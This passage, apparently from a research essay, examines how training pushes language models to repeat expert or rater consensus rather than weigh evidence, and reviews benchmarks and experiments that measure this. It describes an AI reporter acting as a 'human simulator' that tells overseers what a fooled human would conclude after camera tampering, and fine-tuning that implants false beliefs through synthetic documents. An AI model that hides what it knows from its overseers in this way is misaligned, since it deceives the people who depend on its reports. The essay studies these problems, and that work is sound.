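The reinforcement can be strong. In the usual design, the reward model learns scores such that the difference between two responses equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a mistaken answer, so the odds are 7 to 3. Under the training objective described earlier (reward ÷ *c* − *D*), the model does best by multiplying its original odds of giving the mistaken answer by 7/3 raised to the power 1/*c*. If *c* is 0.25, that factor is about 30. A model that began with a 40% chance of giving the mistaken answer would end with a chance of about 95%, even though only 70% of raters preferred that answer.

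Real raters also reward clarity, tone and good sources, and a rater who checks the sources may change their mind. Developers can also hire specialists as raters, which moves the standard from what the public accepts to what specialists accept.

An expert answer key directly rewards a model for giving the answers specialists would give. If the key to a 100-question training exam contained five mistakes that are common in the profession, a model that weighed the evidence perfectly would score 95, while a model that predicted what the profession thinks would score 100. Training would push the first model toward the second only on those five kinds of question. If the five mistakes were typing errors instead, no model could predict them on new questions, and weighing the evidence would be the best policy. As in Krestnikov's experiment, the damage comes from mistakes with a pattern that a model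 can learn.

Answer keys also discourage a model from leaving a question open. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Under this scoring, the astronomer of 1543 who stayed undecided would get no credit, whichever answer the key contained. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know".

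One remedy is to reward accurate confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong scores worsens calibration. Its method has the model state its confidence and adds a Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between that confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This improved both accuracy and calibration. But if experts wrote the answer key, the model learns to predict agreement with them, so a stated confidence of 80% means an 80% chance of matching their answer. Reinforcement learning on forecasts avoids this by scoring them against what later happens.

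### The human simulator problem

A model could learn to give the experts' answer even when it has information that suggests the answer is wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a version of this problem. It was written for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan might tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The people would like to ask the system whether the diamond is really there.

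So they train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions using the model's internal workings. They can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and at least two kinds of reporter would do well on those. The direct translator translates the model's internal information about the vault into terms people can understand. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree in every case that people judge correctly, but disagree when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters most.

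Mistakes in the training answers give the human simulator a higher score than the direct translator, when the two would otherwise score the same. If a person labels a case wrongly, the direct translator loses points for giving the true answer, and the human simulator gains them by making the same mistake.

The same reasoning applies if published research replaces the camera and specialists replace the viewers. A model trained on specialists' answers might learn to predict what a specialist would conclude after reading the literature. Suppose the model has also picked up signs that several influential papers used fabricated data. A direct translator would take this into account in its answer, while an expert simulator would ignore it if specialists haven't noticed the fabrication.

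Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample. They do not show that training usually produces simulators, and they find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy cases would stay honest on hard ones. Their standard has proved difficult to meet. One later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state, on the theory that a simulator would ignore most of that state. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a simulator could defeat this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers a person would find possible.

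*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a more practical approach, training a model on answers judged by evaluators of differing quality and telling it the quality of each evaluator. The trained model is then asked for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. This depends on the model extrapolating correctly beyond the best evaluator it trained with. If weak and strong evaluators share a mistake, nothing in the training examples indicates that an ideal evaluator would avoid it.

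### How an imitator can outperform its sources

A model that imitates people can be more accurate than each of them. If 51 people label yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, by the arithmetic behind the Condorcet jury theorem. A model that learns how often the labelers give each answer and samples at a temperature of 1 is right 60% of the time, like a single labeler. If it always picks the most likely answer, it matches the majority and is right about 93% of the time. Always picking the most likely answer removes errors that only a minority of labelers make, but it also makes the model always repeat an error that 60% of them make.

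Adding labelers does not correct a shared error, which is a mistake that many sources make because of a common origin. Suppose all 51 labelers have learned the same misconceptions, which lead them to the wrong answer on a tenth of the questions, and each is right two-thirds of the time on the rest. Each labeler is still right 60% of the time overall. The majority is now right on about 89% of the questions, and even a million labelers could not raise that above 90%.

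In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that chess models can outplay the people whose games they learned from. They trained models on the written moves of online games, without giving them the rules or a view of the board, and included only games by players below a chosen rating. At a temperature close to 0, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect about 95% of the points. At a temperature of 1, the models lost their advantage over the players they learned from, as the team's theory predicted, because a model that samples from the average of its sources cannot beat the best of them.

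Most of the gain came from a few positions in each game, where lowering the temperature helped the model avoid bad moves that only some players would make. But a third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better players make less varied mistakes, and in common positions the moves of players rated up to 1500 did vary less than those of the weaker groups. The researchers also say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

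In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguished three ways a model can surpass its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about it, and trained language models on that writing.

The first way, denoising, is the majority vote from the chess study. Each simulated expert knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, yet a model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the right answer was still the most common. In a yes-or-no vote, a group whose members were each right only 20% of the time would usually choose the wrong answer.

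The second way, selection, works when people write mostly about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about law, a model can learn correct law even though most people are wrong about it. In the experiment, a model trained on text from experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts, but wrote mainly within their specialties, could reach near-perfect accuracy. Abreu and colleagues present selection as a way to avoid misconceptions that non-experts share. But by their description, the program drew each expert's false beliefs separately, so the experiment did not test a widely shared misconception.

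The third way, generalization, combines facts that don't appear together in any single source. A question might ask for the currency of the country where a person was born, when one expert knows the country and another knows its currency. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. It answered more than 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate step.

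Neither denoising nor selection would have helped with ulcers, because the whole profession shared the error, including the specialists who wrote about them. Generalization might have helped, since a model could have combined Marshall and Warren's observations of bacteria with reports from elsewhere in medicine about what bacteria do to tissue. Generalizing in this way is closer to weighing evidence, and the models in the experiment were weakest at it.

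Zhang and colleagues connect their result to weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues reported in 2023. In that work, strong models trained on weaker models' labels became more accurate than the labels. The later experiments suggest that this improvement should stop at systematic errors. A strong model can ignore a weak teacher's random errors because they have no pattern to learn, but it can learn systematic ones, perhaps especially well.

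### False beliefs implanted by training

In the studies above, the models had little knowledge that could conflict with the errors. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give a model false beliefs that contradicted what it already knew. For each false claim, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, with background and supporting reasons. A language model then turned the description into 40,000 documents, such as research papers, news stories and textbook passages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

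One of the 24 claims was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model gave the false temperature when asked and also used it in other tasks, such as writing software for an oven. To test the beliefs, Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. This lowered belief only slightly. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the false claim over four turns. The trained models mostly stuck to the claim and often argued back, citing details from the invented documents.

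The team also implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before answering, and prompted it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. Its belief in the claims did not fall consistently as the reasoning grew longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square) used the false law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Across the 24 claims, implanting worked better when the original model had assigned a higher probability to the false version. This is at least the direction Bayes' rule requires, since a claim with lower prior odds should need stronger evidence.

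The models did much worse at judging how strong the documents were as evidence. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to name real and respected people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the models adopted the claims equally well in each case. They also replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description. The paraphrases worked about as well on direct questions, although varied documents were better at making the model apply the claim elsewhere. A careful reader who knew that all 40,000 texts came from one description would treat them as one piece of evidence, but each text influenced the model separately during training.

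The models' failure to catch the falsehoods is understandable, because fine-tuning supplied matching explanations along with each claim, and the models had only their own weights to check it against. A person who had read 40,000 consistent books on baking might not do better. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that a model with an implanted belief may be playing a role, or may express the belief only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play, since models they had only told to pretend gave up the claims much more readily when told to scrutinize them.

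### Retracted claims

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes one notice, but earlier articles that cited the paper remain in print and in the training text. A model that repeats claims in proportion to how often they appear in that text will therefore tend to keep repeating the paper's claim.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Without web access, the models labelled 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They also almost never labelled a sound article as retracted, making 55 such mistakes among 34,070 full-text articles. A model that nearly always answers "not retracted" would produce both results. The test measures whether a model can identify a retracted article, not whether it treats the article's conclusions as correct. Some of the retractions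 may also have come after the models' training text ended.

Developers could try to remove such claims after training. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this with claims from computer science, medicine and 91 retracted papers. They wrote several kinds of question about each claim, including true-or-false, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank, and divided them into two sets. They then trained the model to stop giving the paper's answer on the first set and checked whether it had also stopped on the second.

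The training mostly did not remove the retracted claims. With one common method, OLMo 3 gave the retracted paper's answer less often on the first set of questions, falling from 88% to 45%, but only fell from 85% to 78% on the second. The model had learned to avoid the answer to particular questions while keeping the claim. In one exception, a different method applied to a Llama model cut the rate on the second set from 76% to 13%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 65% to 51%.

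The experiment shows that a claim can be hard to remove once a model has learned it, even when the developer knows which claim to target. The high starting figures do not measure how many retracted claims models retain, because Paul and colleagues used OLMo to screen the questions and discarded claims that produced too few usable ones. A retraction also does not mean that everything in a paper is false.

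### Model-written text and shared error

Language models now contribute to the scientific literature that later models learn from. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) searched the Scopus database for 12 terms that language models use unusually often. In 2024, 8.1% of published articles had at least one in the title or abstract. The figure was 15.8% for retracted articles, although there were only 1,657 and the difference may have other causes. Human authors use these words too, so the figures indicate a trend but don't show how many papers were written by models.

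Models also write peer reviews, in which researchers assess one another's papers before publication. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes how papers, reviews and citations can end up in the training data of later systems, along with any errors they contain. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) compared several models that shared a starting point and training procedure and differed only in the mix of sources for the reviews they learned from. Training on model-written reviews made the models' ratings cluster more closely and their reviews more alike in content. If such models agreed about a paper, their agreement would partly reflect a habit they had learned from a common source.

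This narrowing is not inevitable. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), a mathematical study of models that learn from one another's output, cites earlier work in which repeated training stayed stable when new human data kept accumulating, and had very different results when someone verified or corrected the model-written text. For science, it therefore matters whether a paper adds a new observation or restates existing model output.

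Models already make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in rough numerical estimates. Across all 105 pairs of 15 small models, the correlation between two models' errors was about 0.65 after adjustments for extreme values, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Similar training text could explain the correlation, but so could misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key. Neither study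 isolates the effect of text that other models wrote.

Whatever its cause, the correlation limits how much we can learn by asking more models. If *n* models make errors of equal size and each pair has a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average error (its typical squared size) is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times that of a single model. With *r* at 0.65 and 15 models, this is about 0.67, the same reduction that about 1.5 independent models would give, and even a thousand such models would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

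## Test designs that separate deference from competence

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the experts are right on 950 of them. A model that always gives the experts' answer scores 95%. A second model ignores the experts and judges the evidence itself. It is right 90% of the time, whether or not the experts are, so it ranks below the first model even though only the second judges evidence.

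The ranking reverses on the 50 questions that the experts get wrong, where the deferring model gets none right and the evidence-judging model gets 45. These 50 are divergent cases, meaning questions on which the consensus answer and the best-supported answer differ. TruthfulQA's questions don't qualify, because there popular opinion is wrong and the experts are right. A model that always contradicted the experts would get all 50 divergent cases right and the other 950 questions wrong, so a test needs both divergent cases and questions that the experts get right.

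The answer key must also be free of the experts' 50 mistakes. Otherwise it rewards deference, like the flawed training exam described earlier. With those mistakes left in, the deferring model scores 100% and the evidence-judging model scores 86%, because the evidence-judging model loses marks for the 45 divergent cases it got right as well as for its 95 real mistakes on the other questions. This can happen with any imperfect key. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for teaching software to recognize when a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished talking, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are correct. A model scoring much above that would be reproducing the labelers' errors.

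Even with a perfect answer key, scoring answers only as right or wrong can miss good judgment. If the evidence-judging model also learns what the experts think and how often they are right, it does best to side with them every time, like the outsider in the earlier example who combined both opinions correctly. It then gives the same answers as the deferring model and differs only in its confidence. A test that asks for probabilities can detect this difference, because the evidence-judging model's average Brier score is 0.036, compared with 0.048 for the deferring model (lower is better).

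### A formula with two signals

A simple formula describes all of these models:

log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × consensus signal + *c* × evidence signal

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so the multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes addition. Each signal is +1 if it points to "yes" and −1 if it points to "no". The constant *a* is the model's leaning without either signal, and *b* and *c* are the weights it gives the signals.

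If a source answers yes-or-no questions with a known accuracy, its proper weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses a more general version of this rule, for questions with several options, to combine the answers of different language models. In the example, the experts deserve a weight of ln(95 ÷ 5) = 2.94 and the model's own reading of the evidence deserves ln(90 ÷ 10) = 2.20. With *a* at 0, the formula gives these probabilities of "yes":

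| | *b* | *c* | Experts yes, evidence yes | Experts yes, evidence no | Experts no, evidence yes | Experts no, evidence no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | 2.94 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Contrarianism | −2.94 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Evidence alone | 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Both, properly weighted | 2.94 | 2.20 | 99% | 68% | 32% | 1% |

A large *b* is not necessarily a fault. The experts' opinion deserves the full weight of 2.94 here only because their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If a model could assess all the experts' evidence without error, their opinion would add nothing and *b* should be 0. A *c* of 0 is easier to interpret because it means the evidence made no difference to the answer.

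Estimating *b* and *c* is hard with ordinary questions, because experts and evidence usually point the same way. In the experiments in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), the researchers therefore set both signals themselves. In one, a model plays a clinician who must decide whether a patient has appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, which are equally likely at the start. The patient's symptom points to the right diagnosis two-thirds of the time, and so does each colleague's opinion. One colleague who disagrees with the symptom should cancel it out, and two should outweigh it by 2 to 1. The researchers convert the model's answers to log-odds and estimate the weight it gives to each signal, on a scale where the correct weight is 1.

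A weight above 1 on colleagues' opinions may mean that the model is conforming to the group or that it overestimates how reliable its colleagues are. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), which fits a similar formula to people's decisions, acknowledges that the regression alone cannot separate conformity from belief updating. The clinical task also tells the model how reliable the symptom is, so it tests whether the model can use evidence of known quality, not whether it can judge that quality.

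Judging quality requires discernment, which is the difference between how far sound evidence moves a model and how far flawed evidence does. In the earlier drug example, the large randomized trial had a likelihood ratio of 16 and the manufacturer's small trial had one of 2. A good judge's log-odds would rise by about 2.8 after the large trial and 0.7 after the small one, for a discernment of 2.1. A credulous model might move by 2.8 after either trial, so its discernment is 0. If a warning about bad research made it move by only 1.4 after either trial, its discernment would still be 0. A test with only flawed studies would score this blanket skepticism as an improvement.

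To measure how much a piece of evidence changes a model's estimate, researchers need the model's probability before and after seeing it. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) give a model a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug makes a certain gene less active in one line of cancer cells. They then reveal the results of up to 16 related experiments, one at a time, and ask for a probability after each. An experiment that the model never sees determines whether the hypothesis counts as supported, so the answer key is based on a measurement, although researchers chose the threshold for calling an effect real.

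Igoe and colleagues also check whether the updates are the right size. If a result makes a model triple its odds on some hypotheses, those hypotheses should have about three times the odds of being supported as similar ones whose odds it left unchanged. If the outcomes justify only a doubling, the model's updates are too large.

Two people who give the same answer may also need to revise it by different amounts when they see new evidence. For example, one person might estimate from 8 tosses that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and another might estimate the same from 64 tosses. If they have no other evidence, 16 more tosses should move the first person's estimate two-thirds of the way toward the share of heads in the new tosses, and the second person's only a fifth of the way. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares language models with a Bayesian benchmark of this kind.

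These methods need questions where the experts and the evidence disagree and the right answer is known. There are five main ways to obtain such questions.

### Past reversals of expert opinion

Changes in expert opinion are well documented in medicine. Cochrane publishes reviews that assess the available studies on a medical question, and updates many of them as new studies appear. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and the verdict had changed on 512 of them. One of the 512 was whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011, Cochrane's reviewers called for large, well-designed trials to find out. By 2019, its reviewers had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

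Past reversals are difficult to use as tests because the model has usually read the outcome. It may give the 2019 answer because it learned the 2019 consensus, or the 2011 answer because it learned the older one, without considering any trials. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested 12 models on medical reversals. All scored perfectly or nearly so on reversals from years before their training, but did worse on recent ones. We would expect this if models learn about reversals by reading about them, though the recent questions may also have been harder.

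Many reversals also don't come from expert mistakes. In 237 of the 512 changed verdicts that Vladika and colleagues collected, the older verdict was "not enough information", which may have been the right conclusion from the trials available then. The 317 reversals that Ahmed and colleagues assembled include 100 from law, where courts can change the correct answer. When the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision in 2024, it changed the law, so deferring to the Court is the right way to answer.

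Ahmed and colleagues have a partial remedy for 50 of the reversals. They show a model the same old document twice, changing only the date on which the question is supposedly asked, so that the document's advice is valid on the earlier date and outdated on the later one. They then take the rate at which the model gives the old answer on the earlier date and subtract the rate on the later date. The result resembles a measure of discernment, but it tests whether the model discounts outdated advice rather than poor research.

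According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling a model to forget what happened after some date fails because models cannot reliably tell which parts of their knowledge come from after that date. A historical model, trained only on text from before the date, avoids this problem. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests training highly capable models only on old data to test long-range forecasting. The proposed Einstein test uses the same idea to check whether a model trained only on earlier physics could discover relativity. A researcher could likewise train a model on text from before 1984 and show it Marshall and Warren's evidence about ulcers. But an earlier cutoff leaves less text to learn from, so a wrong answer might only show that the model was weak.

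Researchers can also use reversals that happened after an ordinary model's knowledge cutoff. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) has 65 questions written from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. A new review does not always make a new question, because the trials it covers are older and an earlier version may have reached the same conclusion, as was the case for 18 of the questions. On another 11, the conclusion had changed. These come closest to divergent cases, since a model's training text could contain only the old conclusion. But with only 11 questions, a model that got 8 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 43% to 90%.

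### Altered evidence on invented topics

A model can't use hindsight to answer a question about an invented drug. A researcher can write the trial reports, decide which are sound, and add a statement of what experts think, producing as many examples as needed of all four combinations of experts and evidence in the table above. *Trust, but Don't Verify* describes a design of this type, in which colleagues in an invented workplace chat give conflicting estimates. Its Source Preference Index records whether the model's estimate is closer to one chosen source or to the others. *SynthWorlds* (2025) presents the same tasks in two versions, one with real names and one with invented names. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions shows how much its stored knowledge helped.

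A researcher who invents a flawed study, however, usually has to mention the flaw, for example that the trial had 12 patients and no control group. A model can spot the flaw if it has learned a list of textbook warnings. In real research, the most serious flaw may be something the paper leaves out, such as a second analysis that found no effect. Invented experts also have no track record, so there is no correct value of *b* unless the researcher states how reliable they are.

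A related method changes the rules of a familiar task. For example, in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, 27 + 62 = 100, but a model that recites ordinary arithmetic will answer 89. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared models on ordinary and altered versions of tasks. Models that did well on one version tended to do well on the other, but scores could still drop sharply on the altered versions. On a spatial reasoning task, GPT-4 had the highest score under the ordinary rules and also the largest drop when the rules changed. The paper concludes that reasoning and reciting can coexist in a model.

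Models may do worse on the altered tasks partly because those tasks are harder, as base 9 arithmetic is for most people. The tasks also make it explicit that the usual answer no longer applies. A model that can follow a new rule when given one may still fail to notice when it needs one, as doctors had to in 1984, when nobody told them to set aside what they had learned about ulcers.

### Blocked access to the expert summary

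Researchers can hide the experts' conclusion and leave the model to find the underlying studies, as Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) do in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) uses a simpler version that gives the model the studies directly. If the conclusion stays hidden and the model has not memorized it, the model has no consensus to follow, so its score depends on how well it uses the evidence. News coverage and earlier versions of a review can still reveal the conclusion.

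The answer key is still expert opinion, though. Blocking a model's access to the experts' conclusion can therefore show whether it reaches that conclusion on its own, but it doesn't produce cases where the experts and the evidence disagree unless someone later finds the experts' errors.

Some answers in the key also depend on judgment. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* reproduces a Cochrane analysis of two large trials of a cholera vaccine. The risk in the vaccinated group was 0.24 times the risk in the placebo group in one trial and 0.55 times in the other. The reviewers assumed that the vaccine's true effect can vary between settings, and got a combined figure of 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.81. Assuming a single true effect would have given 0.32, with a much narrower interval from 0.27 to 0.38. The reviewers' assumption is more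 reasonable here, because the two trials differ by far more than chance would explain. But a model that assumed a single true effect would still agree with the reviewers that the vaccine works, and disagree only about how precisely we know its effect.

### Future events

Researchers can record experts' and a model's forecasts of an election before it takes place, when neither can have read the result. They can then compare both sets of forecasts with what happens.

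Comparing forecasts with outcomes is slow, since some questions take months or years to resolve, and the results are noisy. Suppose experts give each of many unrelated events an 80% chance, a model gives each a 70% chance, and the true chance is 70%. The model's average Brier score will be about 0.21 and the experts' about 0.22. It would take around 340 such questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error, a common standard for ruling out luck.

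Researchers have to score all the forecasts, or choose the divergent cases before they know the results. If they wait for the outcomes and keep only the events that surprised the experts, a contrarian model will look better than it is. An event with a 20% chance still happens a fifth of the time, so a surprise doesn't mean the experts misjudged the evidence.

Backtesting, which asks a model to "forecast" events that have already happened, is quicker but can leak the answers. Search engines sometimes return pages written after the chosen date, even with a date filter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that the choice of questions can also give away answers. Few articles appear about a company after it shuts down, so questions generated from later articles will mostly concern companies that survived.

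The model may also have memorized the outcome. To detect this, *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares the model's performance on questions that resolved before its knowledge cutoff with its performance on those that resolved after, using crowd forecasts made at the time to adjust for difficulty. Some decline in performance after the cutoff would occur even without memorization, because the model's background knowledge becomes less current.

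### Formally checkable problems

In mathematics, a proof or a calculation can show that expert opinion was wrong. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved it with methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems did not usually use, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). In July, Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map. Anyone can check such a counterexample by confirming that the map is of the right kind and that it sends two different inputs to the same output. A model can't find such results by deferring to experts, because there is no expert answer to copy.

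A formal check covers only the exact statement checked. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) lists ten conjectures that AI was said to have disproved in 2026, but adds that one disproof is reportedly invalid. The system had used a mathematical object that did not meet the conjecture's conditions.

Mathematicians also know that a conjecture is unproved, so a model that looks for a counterexample is not going against a settled consensus. And people usually choose the problem. *Calabi-Yau at 50* observes that nearly all of the recent results came from prompts by serious mathematicians who knew what to ask. Most scientific disputes depend on incomplete and conflicting studies, and a model that is excellent at finding counterexamples may still be poor at judging such studies.

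### Checking a measure against human agreement

Some researchers use questions without an answer key and measure how consistently a model gives the same recommendation. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, wrote 100 questions with two options and no easily verified answer, such as whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn. They asked each model the same question ten more times, then reworded it, for instance by swapping the options or asking which was worse. They then made the question more specific, and finally moved it to a broader or related setting. They graded a recommendation "no warrant" if it changed under repetition or rewording and "strong warrant" if it stayed the same throughout, with two grades in between.

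Vardi and Sedoc compared these grades with human agreement to test whether the grades were meaningful. They recruited 63 people online, collected about 21 answers to each question, and scored agreement from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. Models generally held their opinions more firmly on questions where people agreed more. The rank correlation ranged from 0.145 to 0.585 across seven models and was statistically significant for six.

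Vardi and Sedoc expected this correlation because people imagine different situations when they read a question. Asked whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, one person may think of an engineering student and another of their own child in high school. If the same recommendation is right in both situations, they are more likely to agree. But a model that only defers would probably produce the same correlation. Where people agree, the training text usually gives one answer, so the model learns that answer and keeps giving it. In the two-signal formula, a firm opinion has log-odds far from zero, which either *b* or *c* can produce.

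The agreement score also ignores which option people chose. If everyone preferred one option and a model firmly recommended the other, the result would still count in the measure's favor, as would a model firmly repeating a mistake everyone makes. The opposite problem arises when people are divided despite strong evidence. Asked whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, people split about 14 to 8, so a model that was rightly firm that coal is worse would tend to weaken the correlation.

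Vardi and Sedoc define warrant as distinct from truth and do not claim to measure correctness. They warn that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything. Their second study used 40 questions with expected grades that specialists had written or reviewed in advance. For all six models tested, the average grade never fell as the expected grade rose. This is some evidence that the measure detects more than stubbornness, although the expected grades are themselves expert opinion.

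*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* faces a similar difficulty. The post uses a language model to judge three faults, including "parroting common wisdom", and the model's scores correlated at 0.595 with human ratings. Raters who share the common wisdom may not notice when a model parrots it, and may mistake a well-founded departure from it for an error. According to the post, the correlation also might not hold if developers trained models to raise the score. To check that such a measure detects good judgment, researchers would have to include questions that most people get wrong and see whether the models that answer them correctly receive better scores.

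## How models respond to named experts and majorities

Researchers can measure how much weight a model gives to experts by keeping a claim the same and changing who endorses it. Anooshka Bajaj and Zoran Tiganj did this in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* with Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. The models answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three tests. BoolQ supplies a passage to read, StrategyQA requires several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS asks for moral judgments. Each prompt included a statement that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had given a particular answer. That answer was right half the time, regardless of who had supposedly given it.

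When nine experts endorsed the wrong answer on BoolQ, the tested models gave it 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when nine language models endorsed it. Without any endorsement, the tested models got 10% to 12% of the BoolQ questions wrong, so the experts added about 25 percentage points of error and the language models about 5. The gap between experts and language models was similar on StrategyQA (39.0% and 15.5%) and on the moral questions (63.9% and 38.7%). Friends had about as much influence as language models.

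The models had no information showing that these experts were right only half the time, and real experts who all agree are usually right more often than that. On BoolQ, nine experts who endorsed the wrong answer raised its log-odds in Llama by 7.97 on average. By Bayes' rule, this is the correct shift for nine independent experts who are each right about 71% of the time, which is hardly an excessive estimate of their accuracy. But this calculation assumes the experts are independent, and even a small chance that they were all repeating one source would justify a much smaller shift. Llama was also given the passage, and a good reader with the passage should need little help from experts.

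Some of the influence may come from just seeing an answer in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers told a Gemma and a Qwen model how often a predictor was right on four-option questions, then gave its answer. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is guessing, so its answer should have no effect, and one that is never right should make its answer less likely. Both models moved substantially toward the answer in both cases. They even moved further toward a predictor with a stated accuracy of 1% than toward one with 5%. Seeing an answer can't explain why experts had more influence than friends, since both groups' answers appeared in the prompt. But the results suggest that models don't decide how much weight to give a source by working out how reliable it is.

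### Levels of expertise

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models, with up to 32 billion weights, multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Below each question, they added a line saying that someone thought the answer was, for example, B, and they varied that person's rank. For medicine, the person was a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

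A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, correctly without any endorsement. Its accuracy with each endorser was:

| Endorser | Endorser is right | Endorser is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

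The physician influenced the model far more than anyone else did. The model gave the physician's answer 92.4% of the time when that answer was right and at most 81.3% of the time when it was wrong, so the model was not very good at distinguishing the physician's right answers from the wrong ones. Deferring to the physician would still be a good policy for this model if the physician would score well above 54% on the exam.

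The effect of a first-year student's endorsement is harder to explain. Mammen and colleagues describe the effect as near zero when the student endorses the correct answer, but in their detailed results accuracy fell by 12.7 points. Two Gemma models also did worse on MedQA when a first-year student endorsed the right answer. A medical student presumably does better than chance, so the endorsement should make an answer at least slightly more likely to be right. The models may have learned that beginners' guesses mentioned in text are often wrong.

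The paper concludes that models trained to reason are about as susceptible as others. However, the researchers read each answer directly from the probabilities that the model gave to the options, so the reasoning models never wrote out any reasoning. The experiment therefore shows how these models respond to experts when they have to answer at once. The lack of written reasoning may also be why the 11 models scored only 18% to 36% on the mathematics questions.

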